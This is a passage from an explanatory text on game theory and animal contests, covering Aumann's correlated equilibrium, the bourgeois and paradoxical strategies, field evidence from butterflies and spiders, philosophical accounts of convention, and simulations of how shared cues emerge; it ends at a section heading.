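Players may not need to talk. By Aumann's 1987 theorem, rational players who start with the same probabilities, called a *common prior*, play a correlated equilibrium without any device. The prior assigns probabilities to possible states of the world. Each state specifies everything the players might be unsure about, including both players' actions. If each player's action maximises their expected payoff in every state, given what they have learned, the prior's probabilities for the four pairs of actions form a correlated equilibrium.

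The example game illustrates the proof. In that game, hawk is a best reply only if the other player yields with probability at least 60%. Suppose player 1 plays hawk on two kinds of occasion. Sometimes player 2 looks nervous, and player 1 thinks there is a 95% chance that player 2 will yield. At other times player 2 looks calm but has a new car to protect, and player 1 puts the chance at 65%. Both figures are above 60%, so their average, weighted by how often each kind of occasion occurs, is too. Under the prior, then, player 2 yields at least 60% of the time when player 1 plays hawk, which is equivalent to the obedience condition for "hawk", 2p(HD) ≥ 3p(HH).

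The same averaging gives the condition for "dove", and the general proof follows the same steps. For each thing a player might learn, the proof takes the difference in expected payoff between the chosen action and the alternative, weights it by the probability of learning that thing, and adds up the results. Repeating this for player 2 gives two more conditions. Because the players share a common prior, all four conditions hold for the same set of probabilities.

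Aumann gives an example in which three pairs of actions each have probability 0.3 and the fourth has 0.1. If both players choose hawk in the fourth, this is a correlated equilibrium of the example game. A player who chooses hawk thinks there is a 25% chance that the other will too, and a player who chooses dove thinks the chance of hawk is 50%. Both have a definite reason for their choice, and they average 5.7 each without anyone randomizing.

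Aumann argues that a player's own choice is evidence about what the other will do because the evidence lies in whatever led the player to make that choice. For example, player 1 plays hawk because the other driver looks nervous, which suggests that the other driver will yield.

### Gul's objection

The outcome depends heavily on whether the drivers share a common prior. Suppose each driver in the example game is 90% sure that the other will yield. Hawk then has an expected payoff of 8.1 and dove 6.6, so both drivers maximise their expected payoff by playing hawk, and they crash every time. With a common prior, the probability of a crash is at most 25%, the figure for the worst private device.

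Gul (1998) argued in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* that Aumann's theorem fails to show that equilibrium follows from a Bayesian view of the world. In one of the two interpretations of the prior he considered, it only describes what the players believe now, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. No one held the prior at an earlier stage, so it is unclear what it means for the players to share one. The theorem's conclusion is then unclear too, because it concerns the probabilities that this prior gives to pairs of actions.

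Alternatively, there may really have been an earlier stage at which the players held these beliefs. Gul calls this interpretation "distinctively non-Bayesian". He sees problems in assuming that the players held the same beliefs and in having them assign probabilities to their own actions.

Aumann had already responded in 1987 to the worry about players' own actions. His model describes the game from the position of an outside observer, who doesn't know what either player will choose. It treats player 1's action as uncertain because player 2 is unsure about it, but player 1 is still free to choose.

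Aumann also defended the common prior by contrasting probabilities with tastes. We can ask an expert how likely something is, or criticise a person for wishful thinking, but it makes little sense to ask an expert what our own tastes should be. He added that game theorists already assume shared probabilities when they use mixed Nash equilibria. According to Gilboa, an earlier draft contained another defence, the "empty shell" argument, which Aumann removed because he found a flaw in it.

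Another reply defines a common prior without referring to an earlier stage. If there are finitely many states, the players' current beliefs are consistent with a common prior unless there is some bet between them that both expect to win in every state. The two overconfident drivers fail this test because player 1 would bet at even odds on being the only hawk, and player 2 would take the other side. The test gives the common-prior assumption a clear meaning, but it doesn't show that rational players must satisfy it.

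Without a common prior, the theorem's conclusion is much weaker. Forges and Ray describe a result by Brandenburger and Dekel in which the players' rationality is common knowledge but their priors may differ. Each player must then choose a best reply to some belief about the other, and that belief must be consistent with the other being rational. In chicken, both hawk and dove meet this condition, so any pair of actions is possible, including a crash.

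### Which correlated equilibrium?

Even with a common prior, the theorem doesn't determine which correlated equilibrium the players will reach. Aumann also proves the converse, that every correlated equilibrium can arise from some pattern of information. In the example game, players who satisfy all his assumptions could average anything from 4.5 to 6 3/7 each, or one could always get 9 and the other 3.

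The mixed Nash equilibrium is one possibility. It arises when what each player knows is unrelated to what the other will do, so each always sees a 40% chance of meeting a hawk. Aumann considers this case special and "rather unnatural", because the players must act as if each knew exactly what the other believed about them. But it may describe two strangers quite well. If their information is unrelated and nothing distinguishes one from the other, both still play hawk in 16% of meetings, however rational they are.

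To do better, the players need information that makes one bold when the other is cautious, such as a history of playing each other or a visible difference between them. Aumann mentions two people who went to the same business school, whom an outsider might expect to behave alike. Such a similarity doesn't help players in chicken, because the obedience conditions require each player to be at least as likely to meet a hawk when playing dove as when playing hawk. Players in a correlated equilibrium therefore act alike no more often than independent players who choose hawk just as often.

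## Owner and intruder: a role as the cue

When two animals meet on a territory, one of them was usually there first. If both can tell which one, they can use this as a cue, without a mediator or a conversation. An animal that plays hawk as the owner and dove as the intruder follows the *bourgeois strategy*, and two such animals never fight. Owners win most contests in nature. Biologists have argued for about fifty years over whether this is because animals follow such a rule or because owners are stronger or have more to lose.

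### Ownership in place of the coin

Maynard Smith and Parker distinguished three ways in which contestants can differ. One may have more to gain by winning, perhaps because it has already explored the territory and built a nest there. One may be the better fighter. Or they may differ in a way that affects neither the payoffs nor the likely result of a fight, which Maynard Smith and Parker called an *uncorrelated asymmetry*. They gave no example because they doubted that any real difference has no effect, but they wanted to know whether such a difference could settle contests by itself. If it could, that might explain why intruders give way even though the owner's real advantages sometimes look too small to account for it.

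Suppose each animal is the owner in half its contests and the intruder in the rest. As before, a win is worth V and an injury is worth −C. If all animals follow the bourgeois strategy, each averages V/2, the same as with a fair coin toss. The table shows how four strategies do against bourgeois opponents. Its formulas match those in Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, and its last column gives the averages for the example game. The *paradoxical strategy* reverses the bourgeois one, playing dove as owner and hawk as intruder.

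| Strategy | As owner | As intruder | Average | Example game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | V | 0 | V/2 | 6 |
| Hawk | V | (V − C)/2 | 3V/4 − C/4 | 4.5 |
| Dove | V/2 | 0 | V/4 | 5 |
| Paradoxical | V/2 | (V − C)/2 | V/2 − C/4 | 3.5 |

Bourgeois animals do better than doves by V/4 and better than paradoxical animals by C/4. They do better than hawks by (C − V)/4, which is positive only when V < C, so the bourgeois strategy is an ESS under that condition. If V > C, an intruder does better to fight, just as the loser of a coin toss would.

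A paradoxical animal does worst in the example game because it and its opponent interpret the same cue in opposite ways, like two players who toss a coin and each believe that heads makes them the hawk.

*Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* generalizes the connection with Aumann's theory: "Nature supplies the correlation device". It shows that in contests where roles don't affect payoffs, role-based ESSs produce exactly those symmetric correlated equilibria in which obeying the device is strictly better than disobeying it.

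Roles can therefore also act as private signals. For example, suppose two animals land at random on different perches out of three. Each knows its own perch but can't see the other's, and plays hawk only if it is on the highest. This reproduces the equal-thirds device, since neither animal has the highest perch in a third of meetings. The theorem also covers Duffy and Feltovich's "bad" device, which gives lower payoffs than independent mixing, so a stable rule based on roles needn't be good for the animals that follow it.

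### Why the mixed equilibrium unravels

Now suppose the population ignores ownership and plays the mixed Nash equilibrium. Every strategy then averages 5.4 in the example game, so a rare bourgeois animal does exactly as well as the others.

Bourgeois animals do better than mixing animals once they are common enough to meet each other. Two bourgeois animals average 6 against each other, while a mixing animal averages 4.8 against a bourgeois one. The mixing animal averages 7.8 as an owner, when its opponent yields, and 1.8 as an intruder, when its opponent fights. If 10% of the population is bourgeois, bourgeois animals average 5.46 and mixing animals 5.34, and the gap widens as the bourgeois share grows. In standard hawk-dove, a bourgeois animal averages V/2 against its own kind, and a mixing animal averages V²/(2C) against a bourgeois one, which is less whenever V < C.

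In 1980 Reinhard Selten proved more generally that if two opponents always have different roles, no ESS has animals randomising in either role. Herrmann and Skyrms (2025), in *Invention and Evolution of Correlated Conventions*, call this "rather striking", because even a small difference between the players can change the outcome completely. According to lecture notes by Geritz (2011), the kind and size of the difference don't matter, provided both players recognise it.

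The proof depends on owners never meeting other owners. If owners randomise at an ESS, hawk and dove must earn them the same, so a mutant that always plays hawk as an owner but behaves like everyone else as an intruder does as well as the others. Without roles, such mutants would lose ground by meeting each other. With roles, a mutant owner meets only intruders, and mutant intruders behave normally, so nothing drives the mutants out and the randomising strategy fails the second condition for an ESS.

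The mutants can then increase by chance. Suppose that in the example game they become common enough that owners play hawk half the time. An intruder now averages 5 by yielding and 4.5 by playing hawk, so selection favours intruders that yield. Once intruders yield more often, owners do better by playing hawk, and the population moves towards the bourgeois strategy.

These results assume that strategies with higher average payoffs spread. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Campigotto (2021), in *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics*, consider players who instead copy an opponent who has just done better. A bourgeois intruder yields to a hawk, and the hawk takes everything. A bourgeois owner fights a hawk, and both have the same expected payoff. Bourgeois players therefore sometimes become hawks, but hawks never have a reason to become bourgeois. Eventually everybody plays hawk, although everybody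 would be better off if they all respected ownership.

### The rule in reverse

If the role has no effect on payoffs, the paradoxical strategy is just as stable as the bourgeois one, because swapping "owner" and "intruder" throughout the argument changes none of the numbers. Both strategies produce the same correlated equilibrium as a fair coin toss, and either can invade a mixed population.

Intruders should then win in about as many species as owners do. Kokko and colleagues list studies of dozens of species, from sea urchins to elephant seals, and know of only two reported to follow the paradoxical rule. According to *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, the basic game can't explain this imbalance without an added difference between owners and intruders.

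Maynard Smith suggested such a difference in his 1982 book *Evolution and the Theory of Games*. According to Herrmann and Skyrms, he argued that an owner may value a territory more because it has learned where to find food and shelter, and that ownership may sometimes help in a fight.

A small difference in value can be enough to decide which rule evolves. Suppose a territory is worth 6 to its owner and 4 to an intruder, and an injury costs 10. If animals ignore their roles, the average value is 5 and they play hawk half the time. In that population:

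| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's payoff | 2 | 1.5 |
| Intruder's payoff | 0.5 | 1 |

A rare bourgeois animal gets an average payoff of 1.5, compared with 1.25 for hawks and doves and 1 for a paradoxical animal. The bourgeois strategy can therefore invade even when bourgeois animals are too rare to meet each other, while the paradoxical strategy can't invade. Maynard Smith reached this conclusion in 1982.

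But if the paradoxical rule were already common, the same difference wouldn't remove it. An owner facing an intruder certain to play hawk would get 0 by leaving and −2 on average by fighting. Fighting would be better only if the territory were worth more than 10 to the owner. Maynard Smith and Parker found a similar result in the *war of attrition*, a contest in which the animal that persists longer wins. Both rules can be stable there when owners have more to gain, but a population that starts by ignoring the difference evolves only towards the rule that favours owners.

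Fighting ability could favour owners in a similar way. Strong animals win territories and keep them, so an intruder that meets an owner has probably met a good fighter. Ownership is then evidence about the intruder's chances of winning, even if owning a territory doesn't make an animal stronger.

Another argument is that if intruders always won, each new owner would soon lose its territory to the next arrival, and no owner would hold one long enough to breed. Maynard Smith called this an "infinite regress". It would be bad for the whole population, but that alone doesn't give any one owner a reason to stay and fight.

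In 1978 Geoffrey Parker raised an objection that does concern the individual. Under the paradoxical rule, a displaced owner could retreat a little way and come back as a newcomer, which would entitle it to win. The loser could therefore reopen the contest with the roles reversed. The bourgeois rule is harder to escape, because an animal can't become the owner just by walking away and returning.

### When the rule changes the payoffs

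The values V and C depend on how the population behaves. If intruders always respect owners, a territory is worth more, because its owner can expect to keep it. Retreating also becomes less attractive, since an animal without a territory may never get one. Grafen (1987) showed in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* that respect for ownership can undermine itself in this way.

Suppose only owners breed, territories last a long time, and vacancies are rare. An intruder that retreats can expect, say, 0.2 more offspring during its life, while one that wins the territory can expect 5. Even if losing a fight means death, the loser gives up only the 0.2 offspring it would otherwise have had. If the intruder has an even chance of winning, fighting gives it an average of 2.5 offspring. V is now far greater than C, so the intruder should fight, and the bourgeois strategy isn't an ESS.

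Grafen called this the *desperado effect*. It also explains why a role can be a worse cue than a fresh coin toss. An animal that loses a toss today may win tomorrow, but one without a territory may lose every time. Body size has the same problem, since a small adult stays small. Age avoids it if older animals win, because young animals can expect to win later. A rule that younger animals win would fail, because old animals would have no future wins to protect.

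In such a case, even a small chance of winning may make a fight worthwhile, so the problem remains when owners are somewhat stronger. Grafen concluded that animals should settle minor contests by ownership but fight over long-term territories.

The tropical American spider *Parawixia bistriata* seems to fit this prediction. These spiders build individual webs each evening on a shared framework of silk. Tofilski and Ratnieks report in *Bourgeois Behavior and Freeloading in the Colonial Orb Web Spider Parawixia bistriata* that owners bounced on their webs when another spider came near, and that the intruder left without a fight in 93% of cases. According to the University of Sussex's *Colonial Spiders*, once all the web sites are full, spiders without webs ignore the bouncing and wait at the edge of an occupied web, where they sometimes manage to share a large insect. They no longer give way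 to the owner, though they don't fight for the web.

Kokko and colleagues built a model in which the population's own dynamics determine V and C. Owners breed until they die or lose their territories. Animals without territories inspect occupied ones at a given rate and fill vacancies when owners die. The loser of a fight has some chance of dying. The model includes one probability that an owner defends its territory and another that an intruder challenges the owner.

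The model includes the endless displacement that the paradoxical rule would cause, yet that rule can still be stable. Whenever full respect for owners is an ESS, so is the paradoxical rule. Displacement therefore doesn't rule it out. The difference lies in how a population gets there. Kokko and colleagues started from a population in which everybody fought and ran the model with 1,000 random sets of death rates, inspection rates and injury risks:

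| Where evolution ended | Runs |
|---|---|
| Full or partial respect for owners | 592 |
| Everybody still fights | 398 |
| Paradoxical rule | 10 |

Owners and intruders respond differently to more fighting. When intruders fight more, more of them die, and the survivors have a shorter wait for a vacancy. Waiting becomes a better choice, so intruders become less aggressive. With fewer surviving rivals, an owner is more likely to keep its territory, so defending it becomes more worthwhile. In the ten paradoxical runs, owners had an underlying death rate averaging 44 times that of animals without territories, which is unlikely in nature.

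In these runs all animals were equally good fighters. Kokko and colleagues then added strong and weak ones. In one example, 94% of owners were strong, compared with 48% of non-owners, and intruders challenged owners in about 23% of encounters instead of 40%. Differences in fighting ability strengthened respect for owners, but ownership could settle many contests without them. Partial respect also answers Grafen's question of why an intruder would approach an owner at all if it was always going to retreat.

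### Butterflies in patches of sunlight

The best-known test of the bourgeois strategy began by accident. Nick Davies had just finished a doctorate on birds at Oxford and hadn't yet heard of Maynard Smith and Parker's work when, in the summer of 1976, he noticed speckled wood butterflies circling each other in Wytham Woods. He told the story in Sridhar's *Revisiting Davies 1978* (2018), an interview about the resulting paper.

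Male speckled wood butterflies perch in patches of sunlight on the woodland floor and wait for females. When another male arrives, the two fly up in a brief spiral and the intruder leaves. When Davies removed owners, males from the treetops always took over the empty patches, so males without a patch did want one.

Davies then kept an owner in a net until another male had settled on its patch, and released the owner. The newcomer won every time, even when the original owner had held the patch for hours and the newcomer for only a few minutes. Davies had expected the original owner to drive out the new arrival easily. To check that captivity hadn't weakened the released males, he put some back on empty patches, and they quickly took possession again.

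He also tried to introduce a second male without the owner noticing, so that both would behave as owners. He managed this only five times. When the two males noticed each other, they fought much more intensely than usual. Maynard Smith and Parker's theory predicts this too, since two bourgeois animals will both play hawk if each thinks it is the owner.

If owners won only because they were stronger, the original owners should have beaten the newcomers. The experiment therefore looked like strong evidence that ownership worked as a coin toss, but later studies of the same species had different results. In *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, Wickman and Wiklund (1983) filmed contests that at first averaged 50 and 85 seconds, whereas Davies had seen intruders give up within a few seconds. In *Game theory in biology*, Leimar and McNamara (2023) describe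 field observations in which another male moved into a patch while its owner was away, and the first owner usually won it back after a contest.

Some biologists proposed that the warmer butterfly wins. This would explain why Davies's released males lost, since they may have cooled down in the net while the owner sat in the sun. Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, tested this explanation in two populations and ruled it out. They also concluded that ownership was not an arbitrary cue in this species. Their results suggest that naturally aggressive males win more patches, and that each win makes the next more likely.

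Two other findings support the view that the males differ. In *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly*, more active males were more likely to win, even though none had fought over a territory before. Age and body form mattered little. Leimar and McNamara describe a cage experiment in which males that had recently met females near a territory persisted longer in contests and were more likely to win.

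The patches are valuable. When Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007), in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, put females in an enclosure with one sunlit patch, the male that held it got about twice as many matings as the male that didn't.

Davies now thinks he was too quick to accept the idea of an arbitrary rule. In the interview he suggests that his intruders gave up because patches were plentiful and another would soon be free. He compares the patches to seats on a bus. Where patches are scarcer, he expects longer fights, which might explain the difference between the studies.

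However, this explanation is compatible with a convention. If patches are easy to replace, neither male should risk much for one, yet one of them still has to leave. Plentiful patches make V small compared with C, which is when a cue can settle the contest, but they don't explain why the newcomer should stay and the former owner go. Grafen also thought the bourgeois strategy could be stable in these butterflies, because the patches move and disappear with the sun. The later evidence shows that ownership isn't an arbitrary cue for speckled woods in general, but Davies's results still need an explanation if his released males were as fit to fight as they seemed.

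### Two kinds of spider

Zebra spiders may give a cleaner example. In *Zebra Spiders May Use Uncorrelated Asymmetries to Settle Contests*, Jacques and Dill (1980) watched females on an artificial wall in a laboratory for 22 one-hour sessions. Each spider alternated between staying still and wandering. When two met, they spread or raised their front legs until one backed away. Only three of the 304 recorded contests led to physical contact.

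Stationary spiders won 74 of 80 contests, or 92.5%. Wandering spiders won 84 of 224, mostly against other wanderers. The same spiders were stationary at some times and wandering at others, so permanent differences in strength can't easily explain the result. Spiders that wandered less were also not more aggressive. A spot on the wall seemed to have little value. Spiders stayed for about six minutes on average, hunted well beyond their own spot, and were no more likely to win it when hungry.

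In a laboratory with nothing obvious to defend, arriving first seems to have settled most contests by itself. Jacques and Dill were cautious about applying this to the field, where some spiders keep to one small area and may benefit from knowing it.

The usual example of the paradoxical rule is another spider, *Oecobius civitas*, which lives in groups. Burgess described it in 1976. A spider driven from its hiding place may enter a neighbour's. The neighbour then leaves without a fight and looks for another hiding place, so one disturbance can set off a chain of moves. The other reported case is the goldeye, a fish studied in captivity.

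Neither case is strong evidence that a population has settled on the reverse of the bourgeois rule. Kokko and colleagues cite American Scientist's *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (1998) as a challenge to the usual reading of *Oecobius*. In their own model, the paradoxical rule is stable when an owner loses little by leaving because it can quickly find somewhere else, and the spider's behaviour does resemble this. But a spider running for shelter may also have more to lose than the resident it disturbs. The resident would then give way because of the difference in payoffs, not because it is the owner.

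### Telling a convention from an advantage

Seeing that owners usually win doesn't tell us why, because a convention and a real advantage both predict it. They make different predictions when an experimenter changes the owner:

| Why owners win | Former owner meets a newcomer | Two animals both treat the place as theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | Newcomer wins at once | Unusually long fight |
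| Fighting ability | Better fighter wins | Better fighter wins |
| Value of the territory | Newcomer does better the longer it has stayed | The one that values it more persists longer |

John Krebs carried out the first of these tests on great tits in 1982. He removed owners and let newcomers stay for different lengths of time before releasing the original birds. As Davies describes it, the longer a newcomer had been there, the harder it was to drive out. This makes sense if the birds value a place more as they get to know it, but a pure convention wouldn't produce that pattern once the newcomer counted as the owner.

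Assigning ownership at random also helps, because strong animals then aren't more likely to be owners. *The Effects of Residency and Body Size on Contest Initiation and Outcome* reports an experiment on territorial lizards that ruled out the possibility that owners were better fighters or differed from intruders in temperature or diet. Owners still won more often, even against larger intruders. But contests often escalated to wrestling, which a shared convention should prevent. Knowing the territory or having more to lose could explain why owners tried harder.

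Researchers must also count encounters in which nobody fights. Kokko and colleagues note that most studies record who wins a fight, while the theory concerns who is willing to start one. If intruders respect owners, the best evidence is encounters that end with almost no contest. Turner's 1994 study of cichlid fish left out every case in which the intruder retreated without a fight, and these made up 95% of the total. But counting every retreat can overstate respect for ownership. Grafen notes that an animal looking for a vacancy may visit many owners and leave each time, then fight the weakest. An observer would record many apparent acts of respect and one fight, although the intruder never followed the bourgeois rule.

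Kokko and colleagues think Kemp and Wiklund's butterflies may have been fighting without respect for ownership, since contests began immediately and the more aggressive males won. But they argue that finding an advantage for owners in other species doesn't rule out a convention, because an animal may be a slightly better fighter and also benefit from a rule that owners win. Leimar and McNamara, however, conclude that owners probably win mainly because they fight better or value the territory more. Herrmann and Skyrms describe many proposals for why the bourgeois rule is more likely to evolve than other rules, and refer readers to a 2015 review of respect for property by Sherratt and Mesterton-Gibbons.

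To show how much of an owner's success comes from convention, an experimenter would have to make the advantage of ownership small and see whether intruders still gave way. The zebra spiders come closest to this test, because the same individuals won when stationary and often lost when wandering. Two populations of one species with similar territories but opposite rules about who gives way would be even stronger evidence, because an advantage of ownership could hardly favour owners in one population and intruders in the other.

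## How a population comes to share one cue

In Oberlin, Ohio, local telephone calls once cut out after three minutes. To continue, one person had to ring back while the other waited. People settled on the rule that the original caller rang back. The philosopher David Lewis, who grew up there, used the example in his 1969 book *Convention*. He noted that other rules might have worked almost as well, such as having the person who received the call ring back, or the older of the two, or the one whose name came first in the alphabet.

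Eshel raised the same difficulty for hawk-dove in 2005, in a passage that Herrmann and Skyrms quote. If people gave way to whoever had the longer thumb, they would avoid fights just as well as by giving way to owners, and the rule would be as stable as the bourgeois and paradoxical rules. Stability therefore can't explain why a population uses one visible difference and ignores the rest. Eshel concluded that an explanation needs "further information about historical facts and evolutionary paths".

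### When a shared rule is a convention

*Convention for One*, an essay on Lewis's theory, separates problems in which people want to do the same thing, such as driving on the same side of the road, from problems in which they want to do different things, such as stepping forward and back in a dance. Drivers need no cue because they can all obey "keep right", but a rule for two dancers has to mention some difference between them so that only one steps forward. Chicken and deciding who calls back after a dropped call are problems of the second kind.

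Lewis's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) sets out in full, covers both kinds of problem. A convention is a regularity that everyone follows and expects others to follow, although some other regularity would also have worked. Everyone must also want everyone to follow it, provided that at least all but one do. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Lewis added this last condition to exclude people who coordinate by luck, or who each wrongly think that the other is acting mindlessly.

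Chicken doesn't meet the requirement that everyone want everyone to conform. In the Oberlin case, both people lose if either breaks the rule. In the example game, the loser of a coin toss has a good reason to obey the rule and yield, but would prefer that the winner break it, because the loser gets 3 if the winner obeys and 7 if the winner yields too.

In *Convention as correlated equilibrium*, Vanderschraaf (1995) defined a convention as a correlated equilibrium, where Lewis had used a Nash equilibrium. He added a "public intentions criterion", under which every player wants their intended action to be common knowledge. This seems to rule out private devices such as equal thirds, which lose their benefit if players see each other's recommendations.

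Under Vanderschraaf's broader 1998 definition, a convention is a strict equilibrium, meaning that anyone who deviates alone does worse. It must also be common knowledge that everyone follows the equilibrium and would have followed a different one if their expectations had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the equal-thirds correlated equilibrium in chicken as a convention. The mixed Nash equilibrium doesn't qualify, because players who mix are indifferent between their actions. According to *Quasi-Conventions* (Skyrms 2023), Binmore drops the strictness requirement so that mixed equilibria can be conventions too.

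In his book, Lewis had already treated the traffic-light rule "stop on red, go on green" as a Nash equilibrium, which is correct if the whole rule counts as a single strategy in a larger game. Vanderschraaf's definition applies to the original game, in which each driver has only two actions and the light is outside the game.

Skyrms considered whether conventions should also include plans that people would agree to in advance but might not want to carry out. He imagined a traffic light with a yellow phase, during which drivers should proceed with caution. A driver who commits to obeying the light expects a payoff of 4⅓, compared with 4 from always going. But a driver who sees yellow knows that the other driver has red, and would get 7 by going but only 6 by being cautious. Skyrms concluded that such plans are too unstable to be conventions by themselves and that Vanderschraaf's definition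 is the right one. The problem doesn't arise in chicken, where promising in advance adds nothing.

These definitions explain why people keep to a convention but not how they came to have it. Vanderschraaf acknowledges this, and adds that a full account of how conventions emerge needs a theory of how people end up at one equilibrium rather than another.

### A population that invents its own cues

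Most evolutionary models start with a cue that the modeller has chosen, such as ownership. Herrmann and Skyrms built a model in which new cues keep appearing. Their version of hawk-dove has T = 3, R = 2, S = 1 and P = 0, so players who mix independently play hawk half the time and earn an average payoff of 1.5.

Each individual has an endless list of visible traits, such as thumb length or plumage brightness. Each trait is a random number between 0 and 1, fixed at birth. Offspring inherit their parent's strategy but not its traits, so a rule that favours long thumbs doesn't produce a population with longer thumbs.

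The population starts with one individual that always plays hawk and one that always plays dove. Herrmann and Skyrms represent individuals as balls in an urn, and add two special balls that produce inventions. In each round, the program draws a ball at random:

- If it represents an individual, the program picks 1% of the population, or two individuals if that is more. They pair off and play, and the number of offspring each has depends on its payoff.
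- If it is the first special ball, a newcomer joins with the rule "hawk if my trait is larger than yours, otherwise dove". The rule uses the next trait on the list that no earlier rule of this form has used.
- If it is the second special ball, the newcomer has a rule of the opposite form, "hawk if my trait is smaller".

No one dies, so the population only grows. The table shows how well an individual does, on average, against each type of opponent if it plays hawk when it has the longer thumb.

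| Opponent's strategy | Result | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk if its thumb is longer | Always one hawk and one dove | 2 |
| Hawk if its thumb is shorter | Two hawks or two doves, equally often | 1 |
| A rule about another trait | All four pairs of actions equally often | 1.5 |
| Always dove | Two doves or one hawk, equally often | 2.5 |
| Always hawk | Two hawks or one hawk, equally often | 0.5 |

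A new rule has no advantage at first. Among equal numbers of hawks and doves, its first follower averages 1.5, like everyone else. If a fraction p of the population follows the rule and the rest are evenly divided between hawks and doves, followers average 1.5 + p/2 and everyone else still averages 1.5. When 5% follow the rule, they earn less than 2% more than the others. Whether a rule survives its early stages therefore depends on luck, and selection favors it strongly only once many individuals follow it.

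Rival rules also lower each other's payoffs. If half the population uses thumb length and half uses plumage, everyone averages 1.75. This equilibrium is unstable. If the thumb rule reaches 60% by chance, its followers average 1.8 and those who use plumage average 1.7, so the thumb rule keeps spreading. The only evolutionarily stable outcomes are those in which everyone follows the same rule and averages 2. Each trait has two such outcomes, one favouring large values and one favouring small.

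### How often one rule takes over

Herrmann and Skyrms ran 500 simulations at each of six lengths, from 100 to 600 rounds, and counted a rule as having taken over when more than 75% of the population followed it. After 100 rounds, one rule had taken over in only 5.6% of runs, and hawks and doves together still made up more than 75% of the population in over half of runs. After 600 rounds, one rule had taken over in 26.2% of runs.

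The share of populations in which one convention had taken over was still rising when limits on computing power stopped the experiment. The payoffs suggest it would have kept rising, because a rule that is already common gains on its rivals. But after 600 rounds, nearly three quarters of populations still had no dominant convention, even though they had an unlimited supply of suitable cues.

Populations that found a convention became much larger. A meeting adds an average of three individuals when players mix and four when they share a rule. Herrmann and Skyrms suggest the difference in size could matter if groups compete and larger groups tend to win.

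They also ran 300 simulations of 400 rounds to see whether the first rule invented usually won. It did in 59.4% of takeovers, while the second won in 19.4% and a later one in 21.2%. The small size of the population probably helps an early rule, because a single inventor is a larger fraction of the population and followers of the rule meet each other more often.

The order of invention can represent how noticeable the traits are. Thomas Schelling and Lewis both thought that people coordinate on whatever stands out. In Schelling's example, a couple who lose each other in a department store both go to the most obvious meeting place. If individuals try the most obvious cues first, the simulations suggest that the most obvious one is the most likely to become the shared cue, though this is far from certain.

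This supports Eshel's view that history matters, but it doesn't explain why owners win contests in so many species. If accidents alone determined the cue, we would expect some species to use ownership and others unrelated traits. The widespread success of owners suggests that ownership has some advantage over thumb length, such as its effects on payoffs, which the model deliberately leaves out. The simulated animals also never disagree about whose trait is larger, while two real animals with thumbs of nearly equal length might both play hawk.

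### Choosing whom to visit

A population may favour one rule over another because individuals choose their opponents. In *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*, Foley, Forber and colleagues (2018) simulated agents who learn from experience both how to act and whom to visit. In each round, every agent visits one other agent and plays a game of conflict with it. An agent can therefore use whether it is the host or the visitor as a cue.

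Each agent keeps one set of weights for playing hawk or dove as a host, another for playing hawk or dove as a visitor, and a third for choosing which agent to visit. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to its weight, apart from occasional random mistakes. After each round, the old weights shrink, usually by 1%, and each agent adds its payoff to the weight of the option it chose. Only visitors update their choice of partner, because hosts can't control who comes. Agents don't observe other agents' payoffs or form beliefs about what others will do.

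As a control, Foley and colleagues had agents choose their hosts at random. When hosts and visitors had the same payoffs, half of the populations learned the bourgeois rule and half learned the paradoxical rule, in which hosts play dove and visitors play hawk. When agents could instead learn whom to visit, the paradoxical rule became by far the most common result across almost the whole range of possible payoffs. The results were similar for populations of 20 to 2,000 agents.

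In the example game, a visitor gets 9 with hawk and 7 with dove if the host plays dove, and 0 with hawk and 3 with dove if the host plays hawk. The visitor earns more from a host who plays dove whichever move it makes, so it learns to visit such hosts more often. It also learns to play hawk when visiting, because hawk earns more than dove against these hosts. Hosts then face mostly hawks and learn to play dove.

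The bourgeois rule gets no such help, because visitors are less likely to return to a host who plays hawk than to one who yields. In a population of 20, each agent starts with about a 5% chance of visiting any particular host. With payoffs of T = 1, R = 0.6, S = 0.2 and P = 0, a single visit in which the visitor plays hawk and the host yields raises the chance of returning in the next round to about 10%. If the visitor yields to a hawk, the chance rises only to about 6%, and if both fight, it stays at about 5%.

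### Avoiding collisions without a cue

Agents can also avoid fights without behaving differently as host and visitor. Suppose one agent plays dove as host slightly more often than the others do. Others then visit it more often and play hawk, so it learns to play dove even more often. It eventually becomes a hub that always plays dove, surrounded by agents that always play hawk. These hawks visit only the hub, so they never meet each other. Such networks usually emerge when both players update their ties after a meeting and don't learn separate behaviour for the two roles.

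With separate roles, the hub still has to visit somebody. If it finds another host who yields, it learns to play hawk there and keeps playing dove at home. Both hubs then follow the paradoxical rule. Without random mistakes, the population often stops there, with a few hubs following the rule and the rest always playing hawk. Mistakes lead agents to try new hosts, so the hubs find each other more easily and the rule spreads to everyone. Once every host yields, agents have no reason to prefer one over another, and the hubs disappear.

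Most populations that reached the paradoxical rule went through a stage with hubs first, but some reached it directly. No run ended at the mixed Nash equilibrium. Almost all runs came close to a convention, a hub network or a combination of the two within a million rounds.

Foley and colleagues also varied the payoffs so that playing hawk was worth more at home than away. With random partners, a small difference shifts the results towards the bourgeois rule. When agents learned whom to visit, the paradoxical rule remained more common unless the difference was very large. The paradoxical rule was less common when agents were slow to change whom they visited.

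Foley and colleagues concluded that animals probably defend territories because territories are valuable, and that convention alone would more often favour the visitor. The conclusion about convention depends on what a host loses by yielding. In the model, a host who yields collects S, remains a host and can expect more visitors, whereas an animal that yields its territory may no longer have one. They acknowledge that they assume a host either isn't evicted or can easily find another place, and that severe scarcity could change the result. Their simulation is therefore a better model of hospitality, where a host gives way to a guest but keeps the house, than of a fight over ownership.

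### When some players are stronger

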